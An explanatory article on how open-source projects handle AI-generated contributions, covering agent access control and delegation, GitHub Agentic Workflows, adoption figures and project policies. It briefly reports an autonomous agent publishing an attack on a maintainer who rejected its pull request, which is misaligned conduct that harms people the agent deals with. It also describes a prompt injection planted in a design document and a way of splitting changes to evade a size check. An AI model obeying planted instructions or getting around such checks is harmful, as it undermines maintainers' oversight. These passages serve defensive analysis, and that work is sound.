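# How projects decide which AI-generated contributions to accept, beyond access control for agents

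## How projects take in outside work, and what AI agents changed

Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Much of it is written by people who don't work for the same employer and may never meet, so each project needs a way to take in work from outsiders. A contribution is anything someone offers to a project, such as code, documentation, a bug report or a comment on another person's code. A maintainer is a person who has the authority to accept or reject contributions and is responsible for looking after the result. Since about 2025, a growing number of contributions have come wholly or partly from AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They edit files, run tests and submit changes. Projects have had to decide which of this work to accept, and on what conditions.

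### From an idea to a merged change

Suppose someone uses a library for reading spreadsheets and finds that it crashes on an empty sheet. If the project keeps its code on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, the user can describe the fault in its public issue list. A maintainer may confirm it, ask for details, say the behaviour is intended, or never reply. The maintainers of many projects want to discuss a bigger change, such as support for a new file format, before anyone writes code, because they may not want the feature even if it is built well.

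The user doesn't need permission to write the fix. The licence allows copying, and the user can make a personal copy of the project on GitHub, called a fork, and change it freely. The project usually states its expectations in contribution guidelines, often in a file named CONTRIBUTING. These cover which tests to add, which coding style to follow, how to describe the change and, lately, in many projects, what the contributor may do with AI. The user saves the work as one or more commits, each of which records a change with an author's name and a short message.

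Some projects also ask contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their work, using the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that the Linux kernel's developers adopted in 2004. Contributors certify that they wrote the change or took it from a source whose licence permits this use, and they agree that the record of the contribution will stay public. They do this by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name and email address to the end of the commit message. The certification covers only the right to submit, so a contributor can truthfully sign off code that does not work or that they do not understand. The software that records commits adds the line when the contributor types one extra option, and no mechanism checks whether the statement is true.

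The user then opens a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review. Up to this point the outsider has made every decision, and by default anyone with an account can open a pull request on a public project. Automated tests run, and then the work passes to the maintainers. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts many of the projects that run cloud services, someone must read each pull request, whoever or whatever wrote it, understand it, judge whether it is correct, look for security problems and consider whether the project can maintain it for years. Usually someone must also write comments and questions, and more than one person must review the change. The contributor answers and revises, sometimes over several rounds. A maintainer, who has no obligation to accept the change, then either merges it, meaning adds it to the project, or closes the pull request.

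When maintainers merge a contribution, they take on the work of maintaining it. The next release carries the new code to everyone who depends on the library, and the contributor is free to leave. The maintainers will fix its bugs, adapt it when the code around it changes, respond if it opens a security hole, and deal with the consequences if the contributor had no right to submit it. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal programs, describes the choice of what to merge as an editorial one. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that the people who depend on the library trust him to decide what goes in, and that this responsibility is the same whether AI or a person wrote the patch.

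### Four ways AI enters a contribution

The term "AI-generated" covers several quite different arrangements between a person and a machine. In *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, Manita and Amari (2026) compared the AI policies of six open-source organisations and distinguished four modes of AI involvement because, they argue, treating them all alike is the most common source of mistakes in such policies.

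In the mildest cases, a person uses AI as an aid and remains the author. De Icaza, for example, has AI models review his changes before he ships them, because nobody can remember every old design decision in a seven-year-old codebase.

In another mode, an AI system produces the substance of the contribution and a person submits it. This can be good work when the person is careful. De Icaza uses the term "Promptsplainer" for a careless submitter who sends in a sprawling patch without understanding it and, when a maintainer points out a flaw, pastes the maintainer's comment into a chatbot and posts whatever comes back. The maintainer is then in effect debating with a model, even though the replies come from a human account.

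An agent may also do the whole job, from reading the issue to running the tests, while a person decides whether to submit the result. De Icaza once found a fork of SwiftTerm where someone had set an agent to fix all of his open issues in quick succession. The fixes treated symptoms and were not worth merging. The operator (the person or organisation that sets an agent running and gives it its task) never submitted them, probably because the work was only an experiment.

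An autonomous contribution is one that an agent submits without a person approving that particular submission. In February 2026, an agent using the account name crabby-rathbun opened a pull request to matplotlib, a plotting library, and two days later opened another to SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Manita and Amari treat these as the central open-source examples of autonomous contributions. The first is notorious because the agent later published an attack on the maintainer who had rejected the pull request.

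These four arrangements can overlap. "AI-generated" describes where the content came from, while "autonomous" describes how much control a person had over sending it, and a single pull request can be both. If an operator approves an agent's submissions without reading them, a human has formally approved the work but has barely reviewed it. The distinctions still matter because a rule usually assumes one arrangement and can fail under another. SymPy's policy addressed people who use AI tools. When the agent arrived, someone pointed out on the project's mailing list that the policy presumed a responsible human operator, and that in this case no human would be accountable for what the agent did. Matplotlib prohibited autonomous agents, so a maintainer could close the pull request on that ground. But that prohibition alone doesn't cover a person who pastes review comments into a chatbot.

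A rule can also exclude contributions its makers weren't worried about. De Icaza submitted a small bug fix to Godot, an open-source game engine, after his team had tested it in production, and disclosed that AI was part of his workflow. Godot rejected the fix under its AI guidelines. He sympathises with wanting to protect volunteer reviewers from code that its submitters haven't tried to understand, but he objects to rejecting a fix because of how it was made.

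The DCO has a similar gap. Manita and Amari argue that sign-offs, contributor agreements, codes of conduct and review customs all depend on a legally accountable person who can vouch for where the work came from and answer questions about it. An agent can add a "Signed-off-by" line but has no legal standing to make that promise, so the line certifies nothing unless a person vouches for the work.

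### The scale in autumn 2026

The largest count comes from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on activity across its platform, published on 28 October. More than 40% of the pull requests in September began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. The September number was 110 million, roughly six times March's, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub says the growth sped up around June and mentions better models, wider use of agent tools and the spread of cloud-based agents, but it doesn't attribute the rise to any one of them.

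Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub counts pull requests whose first draft came from an agent it could detect. The figure is therefore a minimum, and it is not a share of lines of code. It also does not distinguish between the four modes, since a pull request that starts with an agent's draft counts whether the operator later rewrote half of it or never looked at it. The published numbers imply about 108 million pull requests of all kinds in March and at most 275 million in September. Pull requests without a detected agent must then have grown as well, from about 90 million to perhaps 150 or 160 million, though some of that growth may come from agents that GitHub failed to recognise.

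It would be a mistake to read 40% as the share of agent work in a typical open-source project's queue. GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories, the stores of code that companies keep for themselves, where the operator of an agent and the reviewer of its work often have the same employer. Counts confined to open source come out much lower:

| Source | What it counts | Where | Change |
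|---|---|---|---|
| aiworld.eu's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) | Pull requests with an agent as co-author | 1 million open-source repositories | 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026 |
| *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) | Commits with an explicit sign of AI involvement | 5,682 repositories behind the most-depended-on packages | 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026 |

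These numbers and GitHub's cover different months, count different units and look for different signs of AI, so they cannot be compared directly. The choice of signs and projects alone can change the result considerably. An analyst at the research firm RedMonk looked for two kinds of declared AI involvement in fifteen large projects and found it in under 1% of commits from the first half of 2026. For the same six months, *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* gives 4.13%, using four kinds of signal and a far larger set of projects. Both counts leave out contributors who declare nothing. De Icaza, who counts any involvement of AI, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he now receives include it. That is one maintainer's estimate for one library, but it suggests that declarations can miss a large share of AI use.

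All three series rise steeply. NEWSru.co.il's *Более 40% запросов в GitHub делают ИИ-агенты* (2026) reports that in September maintainers and teams merged 90% of agent-assisted pull requests within two weeks, against about 86% of those without an agent. In February the rate for agents had been 83%. This is evidence against the idea that agents send mostly rubbish. It is weaker evidence about strangers' contributions to volunteer projects, because the figures probably include programmers who set an agent to work on their own team's code and then merge the result. A merge also shows only that somebody accepted the change, not how carefully they reviewed it.

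### Cheap to produce, still costly to judge

For most of open source's history, the effort of writing a change limited how many changes arrived. De Icaza recalls that when users asked why a program lacked some feature, the stock reply was "Patches welcome." He writes that maintainers could say this safely because they mostly knew no patch would come, since learning an unfamiliar codebase was too hard. When a patch did arrive, maintainers could infer a little about its author from the mere fact that it existed, because anyone who wrote one had usually learned something about the code.

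Agents removed most of the effort of preparing a contribution. The discussion that led Kyverno, a tool that enforces rules on cloud systems, to adopt an AI policy began when one maintainer told the others that twenty pull requests had arrived in fifteen minutes. The maintainers wondered whether bots had made them and whether any were useful, and one found the number itself discouraging. According to the CNCF account, the problem is human attention, because AI made contributions easy to generate but no easier to review. An agent's operator may need only a few minutes to commission twenty pull requests, but a maintainer must read and check each one before deciding whether to accept it, even those that deserve rejection. Thoughtful contributors further down the queue also wait longer.

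Agents' pull requests are also more likely to change more than one file. Rojas reports that about 87% of those GitHub detected did so, compared with 79% of the rest. The same imbalance affects contributions other than code. In February 2026, the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its paid programme for security reports because low-quality AI reports had made sorting submissions unsustainable.

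AI has also reduced the work of reviewing to some extent, because it speeds up the search for defects. Before reading a contributor's patch line by line, de Icaza runs it through review tools from two AI companies, which find architectural flaws and rare side effects that would take him hours to trace by hand. Maintainers still have to judge whether the project wants the change at all and, if they accept it, maintain it for years. On the whole, de Icaza is glad of AI's effect on contributions. Where he once got bug reports, he now gets detailed pull requests, each one proof that a user hit a real problem, and their quality has gone from plainly wrong to roughly right within about a year. But he pays for the models himself, and he concedes that a handful of overstretched maintainers on a large project would struggle to work as he does.

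A project in this position has to decide which contributions it will accept, from which of the four modes, and why. It then needs a way to tell whether a contribution meets those conditions, even though a pull request may look much the same whoever or whatever produced it. Somebody also has to answer for a contribution that violates the rules or breaks the software, which is hardest to arrange when no person approved the submission.

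## What access control for AI agents decides, and what it leaves open

Before a maintainer sees a pull request, the hosting platform has checked whether the sender may open one. This check is part of access control, the technical system that determines which identity may perform which action on which resource, such as a file, a mailbox or a repository. Authentication first establishes who is making a request, for example by checking a password or a cryptographic key. Authorisation then determines what that identity may do, such as read the code, open or merge a pull request, or delete the repository.

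An agent complicates both steps because it acts for someone else. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, argue that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an agent, which person the agent acts for, and that this person granted the permissions the agent is using. Delegation means that a person gives an agent some of their authority, and many designs for it build on a standard older than today's agents.

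### How a person lends authority to an agent

That standard is OAuth, which lets one program use an account on another service without learning the password. A calendar service can use it to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline, for instance. Suppose Dana, who uses the spreadsheet library from the earlier example, wants her agent to submit changes to it. With OAuth, the process would go roughly like this:

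1. The agent's software sends Dana to an authorisation server, which the platform trusts to identify users and issue permissions. She logs in there, so the agent never sees her password.
2. The server shows her what the agent wants to do, and she consents or refuses. The permissions she grants are the scope, for example "read this repository and open pull requests in it".
3. The server gives the agent an access token, a piece of data that records the scope and an expiry time. The agent attaches it to every request.
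4. The platform checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that its scope covers the requested action. If so, it carries out the request, even if Dana went to bed hours ago.

The platform still applies its own rules to Dana. If she isn't allowed to merge changes, a token she issued doesn't allow her agent to merge them either.

A token designed for delegation identifies both Dana, in its "sub" (subject) field, and the agent, in its "act" (actor) field. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, recommends this arrangement because the platform's log can then show both who granted the authority and which agent used it.

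Often, however, an agent reuses its user's credentials. It logs in with Dana's password or key, or uses a website in a browser where she has already logged in. The platform then can't distinguish the agent from Dana, so its log attributes the agent's actions to her. The agent can do anything she can, and she can't shut it out without changing her own credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, the fixed secret codes that programs use to log in.

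A project therefore can't tell from the access records whether a pull request from Dana's account came from Dana or from an agent. A token with both their names would show which, and could later help to find a responsible person, but only if her agent uses such a token.

### What the proposals for agents guarantee

An ordinary login uses a credential that identifies the user. South and colleagues add two more. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. A delegation token, signed by the user, links the agent to the user and specifies the scope of the agent's permission, when it expires and how it can be cancelled. A service that checks all three credentials can confirm who the user is, which agent is acting and what the user has authorized it to do.

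The design offers weaker guarantees about what the agent does with its permissions. South and colleagues distinguish resource scoping, which limits what an agent can touch, from task scoping, which limits the jobs it may do. Ordinary software can easily make a directory read-only for one agent, but turning "draft a financial report" into a complete list of permitted operations is much harder. A user can express such limits in plain language, but South and colleagues consider it too ambiguous, and too easy for an attacker to exploit, to be the only safeguard. They suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into precise rules about resources, which the user reviews before they take effect, though the user may miss a translation error. Dana could confine her agent to one repository in this way, but she couldn't write a rule about resources that limits it to submitting changes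 the maintainers will be glad to have.

South's OpenID Foundation paper concludes that OAuth, an existing standard, works well when one organisation controls both logins and permissions and the user is present while the agent works. It may fall short when an agent crosses organisational boundaries, keeps working long after the user has left, or serves several people at once. For long jobs, the agent can send an approval request to the user's phone and do other work while it waits. But someone with dozens of agents could face thousands of requests and start approving them by reflex.

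Access control is also harder in shared codebases. OAuth's designers had one user in mind, and South found no popular protocol for an agent that works for a whole team. If the agent uses one member's access, it may write confidential information where colleagues without that access can read it.

### When agents delegate to other agents

Dana's agent might hand the tests to a second agent, which asks a third to measure performance. Each agent should get only the authority its part of the job requires, so the third can run a benchmark but can't open a pull request. Specialists call this narrowing of authority at each handoff "scope attenuation."

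An agent can get a token with narrower permissions from the authorisation server at each handover. This keeps control in one place but adds delay. With some newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, whoever holds a token can make a more restricted version of it without contacting the server. This is quicker but makes permissions harder to withdraw. South writes that if Dana cancels her first agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to cancel the tokens it has already passed on. The server can restrict how many operations each token allows, which limits the damage if the cancellation arrives late.

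Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, rely less on tokens, whose contents stay fixed once a server has issued them. Their system keeps a live record of who has delegated to whom and consults it at every request. They prove that if an agent may perform an action on a resource, there must be a person for whom all of the following hold:

- The person may perform that action on that resource under the organisation's existing rules.
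- An unbroken chain of currently valid delegations runs from that person to the agent.
- The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the resource.

If someone removes a link in the chain, or a time limit runs out, the agent loses access at the next check unless another person satisfies all three conditions. People's own permissions don't change. The added delay seems acceptable. In tests on artificial data with up to 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than seven milliseconds, although the average check in the largest cases took about twice as long as without the agent rules.

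The main example is a team of coding agents. Alice delegates to a planning agent, which gives one agent permission to read a design document and can give another permission to change the repository. Someone has hidden an instruction in the document to push the repository's contents to production. The first agent may try to follow it, but the system refuses because nobody delegated that action to that agent. The second agent can push code only through its own chain of delegation back to Alice.

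This guarantee holds only for requests that pass through the check, and each system's designer must define when one scope is narrower than another. The architecture also assumes a central authority that all the agents can reach. Open-source contributions fit that assumption poorly, because Dana's agents may run on her laptop or on a vendor's servers, where the library's maintainers can't see the agents' delegations to one another.

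Otsuka and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that no deployed protocol can prove at the third or fourth handover which person authorised which agent to do what. They say this is because no widely used token format carries a verifiable record of the whole chain of delegations, and because services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing scopes, so software can't reliably detect when an agent passes on more authority than it received.

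Even a perfect chain would show only where the permission came from. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent following an attacker's hidden instructions still has valid credentials. In Alice's team, the agent with permission to push code could push bad code, and every access check would succeed.

### A deployed design: GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub has built several of these ideas into a product called GitHub Agentic Workflows. Maintainers describe a recurring task in plain English, such as sorting new issues or writing missing tests, and a coding agent performs it inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running automated jobs. GitHub made the product generally available for every repository on its site on 28 October 2026, as Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*.

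By default, everything in an ordinary GitHub Actions job shares the same level of trust, so a misbehaving agent could read passwords and contact any server on the internet, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026). Agentic Workflows addresses this by splitting the work into stages with different permissions.

The agent runs first, in an isolated environment with read-only access to the repository. It can't open a pull request itself and can only save a proposal for one. When it has finished, a second job uses another AI agent, also without write access, to check the proposal for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. If this check finds no threat, a third job opens the pull request, with only the write permissions needed for that type of action. Maintainers list the permitted types of action in advance and can cap the number of pull requests. According to GitHub's *Security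 Architecture*, this separation guarantees that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify the repository.

The guarantee depends on the configuration. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections do not cover workflows in which someone grants write permissions directly or adds custom jobs. GitHub advises reviewing custom steps and integrations separately, and notes that the staged design does not help if someone grants the wrong permissions when creating a credential or writing the configuration.

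Agentic Workflows also governs only the agents that a project runs itself. Dana's agent runs elsewhere and sends its work from a fork, like any other outsider. For such pull requests, GitHub gives automated jobs read-only permission by default. This protects the repository while the newcomer's code is tested, but it doesn't help a maintainer decide whether to merge it. GitHub leaves that decision to people even for a project's own agents, and instructs users on the product's home page to "Review generated changes before merging".

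### The caching change: two separate tests

Suppose Dana's agent now uses its token to submit a 400-line change that adds a cache to the spreadsheet library. The first time a program opens a sheet, the library will keep the result in memory so that it can return it faster the next time. The platform and the maintainers face different questions about this change, which can be written as two tests:

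- **permitted**(identity, action, resource, context)
- **acceptable**(contribution, evidence, contributor, project rules)

For the first test, the identity is Dana's agent acting for Dana, the action is opening a pull request, and the resource is the library's repository. The context includes the time, which is 2:10, and the token expires at 3:00. The platform allows the action in a fraction of a second. It would do the same for a four-line change or for 400 lines of nonsense, because it doesn't examine the change itself.

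The second test starts with the change. A maintainer notices that if someone edits the spreadsheet between two reads, the cache may return the old numbers. The code passes all its tests, but none of them edits a file between reads. A server that opens thousands of spreadsheets could also run out of memory. If the maintainers think caching belongs in the programs that use the library, they would decline even a flawless version. Their evidence includes the test results, any speed measurements and Dana's answers to their questions. They also apply the project's acceptability rules, which set out what contributions it will take, regardless of who has permission to submit them. This second test can take days, and the answer may change as Dana revises the code.

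Each test can come out either way, whatever the result of the other:

| Permitted? | Acceptable? | The caching change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The token is valid, the cache notices edited files, the maintainers want it and Dana can explain it. | A maintainer merges it. |
| Yes | No | The token is valid, but the cache returns old numbers. | A maintainer asks for changes or closes the pull request. |
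| No | Yes | The cache is sound, but the token has expired. | The platform refuses the request. Dana can renew the token or submit the change herself. |
| No | No | The token has expired and the cache is faulty. | The platform refuses the request, and no maintainer spends time on it. |

The agent's pull request to matplotlib and de Icaza's fix for Godot both belong in the second row. The platform allowed them, but the projects' rules excluded them whether or not the code worked. In the last two rows, the platform refuses access whether the cache is good or bad, so an access refusal is not evidence about the quality of the work.

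Merging is also an action, so the platform runs the first test again when someone tries to merge. The maintainers pass, but Dana's agent doesn't. Access control determines who makes the decision about the cache, but not how they should make it. If the maintainers gave an agent permission to merge, the platform would let it merge either the faulty cache or the sound one.

### Is acceptability only finer-grained access control?

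A designer of access systems might object that the second test is just the first with more inputs. Access rules already use time and location, and a project could add facts about the contribution. For example, the platform could refuse any pull request that exceeds 300 lines, lacks a label disclosing AI use or fails the automated tests. Dana's 400-line change would then fail the first test, and no maintainer would need to look at it.

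Access control can do more than check fixed lists of names and actions, and existing products already do so to some extent. The threat check in Agentic Workflows examines the proposed code before anything reaches the repository. GitHub (2026) has also introduced "assisted permissions" for Copilot, its coding assistant. When Copilot needs permission to run a command, open a web address or use a location on the user's disk, a language model assesses the request. Clearly safe requests go ahead, and the user decides on the rest.

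The objection holds for facts that a machine can read. A project can make size, labels, test results and a contributor's history conditions of access, and some projects use that history in settings that restrict who may submit. Each project chooses whether such a fact belongs to the first test or the second.

Other parts of the second test are harder to move into access control. A token can't show whether Dana understands the cache. A field stating that she does would record only a claim, and her agent could fill it in. A maintainer could get better evidence by asking her what happens if the file changes between reads, though she might paste the question into a chatbot. A token may also be unable to show whether the change fits the project, because the maintainers may never have discussed caching before this pull request arrived. The platform would then have no decision to look up when the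 agent presents its token.

An access system can enforce a rule that nobody merges a change without the maintainers' recorded approval. But it only checks that the approval exists, and the maintainers still have to decide whether to give it. Ibrahim and Li treat approval by several people in this way. A trusted outside component confirms that enough people have agreed, and the access rules rely on its confirmation. Ibrahim and Li don't model how those people decided.

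An AI reviewer could supply the verdict instead, and might well notice that the cache returns old numbers. The maintainers would still have to work out what they want for the project and write it down, and the reviewer would be judging the contribution rather than checking a permission. The objection therefore holds for enforcement, since a platform can turn any verdict into a condition of access, but a person or an AI still has to reach that verdict.

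Simple conditions are also easy to satisfy without improving the work. Under a 300-line limit, the platform would refuse any 400-line cache, sound or faulty, but Dana's agent could get a faulty one past the check by splitting it into two 200-line pull requests.

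## Ban, allow on conditions, or judge the work alone

Maintainers can decide before any pull request arrives whether the use of AI should affect a contribution's acceptance. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) examined the public rules of 67 well-known open-source projects as of February 2026. They found that 14 projects mainly prohibit AI-generated work, 40 allow it under AI-specific conditions, and 13 apply their existing quality standard regardless of the tool used.

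### The case for each position

The argument for banning all AI-generated code is that review can't catch some of its risks. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, declines contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content" because its maintainers consider the copyright and licence status of such output "ill-defined". Developers of the NetBSD operating system presume that code from a language model is "tainted" and won't commit it without written approval from the project's core team. If the cache that Dana's agent wrote for the spreadsheet library reproduced a passage from a program with an incompatible licence, a maintainer could check every line for errors without noticing.

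In the largest group of projects, maintainers think the risks are acceptable if the contributor manages them. The maintainers of CloudNativePG, which runs the PostgreSQL database on cloud systems, would rather have contributors carry "the burden of proof" than ban AI completely. They tell contributors that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer to a reviewer. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, permit AI "solely in an assistive capacity" and require contributors to disclose it. Under rules like these, Dana could submit her cache, but she would first have to spend some of the time the agent saved her on testing the code and making sure she could explain it.

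Oh My Zsh, a collection of add-ons for a command-line program, judges the work alone. Its maintainers describe their approach as "Not a moral stance. Not a ban. Just clarity around expectations and accountability." Contributors to curl have the same licensing and quality obligations "independent if AI is used or not". Under this approach, Dana's cache is a problem because it returns old numbers, and it would be just as bad if she had typed it herself. The maintainers also don't have to work out who or what wrote it.

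Yang and colleagues found that 23 of the 67 projects mixed two positions. When two of the researchers classified the projects independently, they disagreed most often about whether a policy set conditions on AI use or only applied an ordinary quality standard. Of the projects that allow AI on conditions, 43% still ban some contributions outright, such as wholly generated pull requests or unverified security reports.

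### How common each position is

Fourteen projects in 67 is not an estimate of how common bans are. Yang and colleagues started from the 800 most-starred repositories on GitHub and then followed links from one policy to another, looking for variety. (A star is a user's bookmark, and researchers use stars as a rough measure of popularity.)

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, sampled more systematically, taking the 2,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that had at least 100 commits and some activity in 2026, excluding forks. They searched each repository for dedicated AI policy files, mentions of AI in the contribution guidelines, and policies in the instruction files that coding agents read. After removing false matches by hand, they had 245 repositories with an AI policy, about 12%. They then added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations,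 such as the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281.

| Content of the policy | Share of the 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code contributions | 14.9% |
| Forbids AI in every kind of contribution | 5.3% |
| Forbids AI in communication, such as comments and review replies | 27.8% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement, such as understanding, reviewing and testing the work | 67.3% |

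The 83.3% covers both conditional permission and the tool-neutral approach. Judging by the last row, permission usually comes with conditions. Almost half of the policies also require disclosure. Bans on AI in conversation are nearly twice as common as bans on AI in code, so a fair number of maintainers will accept AI-generated code but want to discuss it with a person.

The search found no AI policy for about 88% of the popular repositories. It would have missed policies on projects' own websites, but most of these projects probably have none. Their maintainers presumably judge AI work by their ordinary rules by default, which resembles the third position. Bans are rare by this measure. Even if all 42 policies that forbid AI code had come from the 2,000 popular repositories, they would amount to only 2% of that total.

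Someone who follows the public debate could easily get a different impression. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) combines two collections of policies, covering 209 projects in all. The first is a set of 118 policies that Hora and Robbes had found in the 1,000 most popular repositories, where 69% of projects allowed AI. The second is a list of 106 projects that volunteers maintain for people debating the subject, where 36% prohibited any AI use. The volunteers deliberately include projects that reject AI, while people have little reason to list a project that only adds a permissive sentence to its guidelines.

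Popularity on GitHub probably biases the count the other way. The most-starred repositories include AI products such as the agent OpenClaw, whose maintainers call AI pull requests "first-class citizens". Some of the firmest opponents of AI host their main repositories elsewhere. Zig, a programming language with a strict AI ban, left GitHub for the code host Codeberg, partly because GitHub kept promoting its AI features. Hora and colleagues had to add Zig's policy by hand.

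### Why projects prohibit AI

Robles and German collected the reasons that 42 prohibiting projects gave. (These are not the same 42 as in the count by Hora and colleagues, although the two sets overlap.) An AI model made a first pass through the policies and the researchers then checked every case. A project could give several reasons:

| Reason | Projects | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer burden | 34 (81%) | Plausible but poor submissions use up reviewers' time. |
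| Code quality | 33 (79%) | AI code can pass a quick review and still be subtly wrong. |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 (57%) | A model may reproduce code that the project has no right to use. |
| Certifying authorship | 15 (36%) | Contributors can't honestly sign the DCO for code of unknown origin. |
| Trust and culture | 15 (36%) | Review should be a conversation between people who understand the work. |
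| Learning | 14 (33%) | People who let AI do the work don't grow into maintainers. |
| Ethics | 8 (19%) | AI companies exploit workers and authors, and damage the environment. |
| Security | 3 (7%) | AI code may contain vulnerabilities that reviewers miss. |

The two most common reasons, quality and the burden on maintainers, don't explain why a project chooses a ban. Robles and German also studied 34 projects that allow AI on conditions. All of them mentioned quality, and 30 (88%) complained of the burden on maintainers, a slightly higher share than among the prohibiting projects. The groups differ more on copyright, which 57% of the prohibiting projects raised, against 26% of the others, who mostly made it the contributor's responsibility. Robles and German list no ethical objections for the conditional group. Some projects don't fit neatly into either group, however. Robles and German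 quote Jellyfin, a media server, for both, because its maintainers reject careless "vibe coding" but accept disclosed AI code.

Some of these reasons, most clearly quality and security, would weaken as models improve. Evidence about these two goes out of date quickly. For example, de Icaza saw a marked improvement within about a year.

Better models would only partly reduce the burden on maintainers. Maintainers would receive fewer broken patches, but they would still have to read the good ones, including those for features they don't want. The effort of preparing a patch also discourages careless submissions, an effect the maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, call "natural effort-based backpressure". More capable agents would weaken it further. AI reviewers could do some of the reading if the project is willing to use them.

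Questions of copyright and authorship depend more on courts, legislators and the choice of training data than on a model's skill. Some legal concerns are specific to one project. Asahi Linux, which reverse-engineers Apple's computers so that they can run Linux, forbids AI contributions partly because models could have been trained on confidential or leaked Apple material, a concern that Robles and German quote.

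Better models wouldn't resolve the objections about trust and learning, and might strengthen them, because the more an agent can do alone, the less its user has to learn about the project. A more capable model also wouldn't be any more ethical if its developer trained it the same way.

Robles and German also sort the 42 projects by main motive: 18 put quality first, 16 wanted to avoid legal uncertainty and 8 objected on ethical principle. They expect that better output or clearer law could lead some projects in the first two groups to reconsider. That may be too optimistic about the first group. The sorting has no separate category for trust or learning, and a project that cares about those could keep its ban even after AI-generated code becomes good.

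### Zig: betting on people

Zig's ban covers prose as well as code, and the argument for it is mostly about learning and trust. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Loris Cro (2026), who works for the foundation that develops the language, writes that maintainers could often make a change themselves in less time than it takes to coach a newcomer through it. Zig's team tries to coach newcomers anyway, because most of a contributor's value comes later, once they know the codebase and have earned the team's trust. Cro compares this to poker, where players are said to play the person and not the cards, because a first pull request is a bet on its author.

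Most AI users had been bad bets for Zig. Some sent pull requests that didn't compile, and others sent 10,000 lines as their first contribution. A few denied using a model, then answered reviewers' questions with its mistaken output. Cro accepts that a good contributor might use AI. But Zig already receives more pull requests than its core team can handle, and he thinks it is irrational to bet on AI users when many other people could contribute without that risk.

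Critics objected that nobody can reliably tell whether a contribution came from a model. Cro replies that they have missed the point, because the team is choosing whom to invest in. That answer is reasonable for long-term contributors, since anyone who doesn't understand the code will eventually show it. It is less convincing for a small fix from a stranger who never returns.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called Cro's essay the best case he had seen for a blanket ban, but he also pointed to a possible drawback. The developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, maintained their own version of Zig and had made its compilation four times faster. They said the ban was why they didn't plan to offer the improvement to Zig. A core Zig contributor then explained that the team would have refused this patch anyway, because it affected the design of the language itself.

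Another reply, the blog post *Contributor Poker*, accepts Cro's reasoning but doesn't apply it to every project. It argues that projects built around a community will restrict AI, projects built around speed will accept it, and both choices are rational. On the Zig forum, most of the first replies in the thread *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* were warm, but one person had concluded from watching the project that reporting a simple bug gets noticed sooner than sending a simple fix. If so, the team doesn't always have time to bet on contributors. Cro admits that good pull requests have waited so long that their authors may have lost interest.

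The weakest premise is that there is a large pool of people who don't use AI. If most pull requests came to involve AI, as de Icaza thinks his already do, Zig would turn away most newcomers, including many who would have learned the codebase. Cro says the team will adjust the policy as it learns more.

### postmarketOS: refusing to take part

postmarketOS, a Linux-based operating system for phones, used to discourage AI without forbidding it. In an earlier version of postmarketOS's *AI Policy*, the developers wrote that they "strongly advise against" such tools. They discussed the policy at a gathering in February 2026, and according to LWN's *postmarketOS FOSDEM 2026 and hackathon recap* they agreed to state clearly that they didn't want generative AI in the project. Smith, in *AI policy*, the proposed change that followed, made the prohibition explicit and separated the rules from the reasons.

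The current *AI Policy* forbids contributors to submit anything made wholly or partly by generative AI, or to recommend AI tools to other members for solving problems with postmarketOS. The developers give ethical reasons first, then discuss the burden on maintainers. Their ethical objections are to the energy and water that AI consumes, the working conditions of people who help build the models, and training on authors' work without consent or payment. They add that AI companies' data collection overloads open-source servers and that employers use AI to justify layoffs. They don't want to perpetuate these harms "even if only indirectly".

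This argument doesn't depend on whether AI code is good, but the ban may still rule out useful work. To get Linux running on a phone, developers often have to write drivers from incomplete specifications by trying a value, seeing how the device reacts and trying again. An agent could do that all night. In the Hacker News thread *PostmarketOS in 2026-02* (pantalaimon, 2026), one defender of the ban said that the quality of the agents hardly mattered, because review would be the bottleneck either way. A limit on the number of submissions might address that workload concern just as well as a ban.

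A harder reply comes from people who share the ethical objections but doubt that a project's contribution rules are the right place to act on them. Hertzog (2026), in *Debian’s General Resolution on AI and LLM*, writes that he would make AI disappear if he could. If he were a lawmaker, he would make AI companies document their training material and pay for it, and would tie new data centres to new renewable energy. But as a developer of Debian, a Linux distribution, he also worried about dividing the community and putting off newcomers with a choice that might be hard to defend in the long run.

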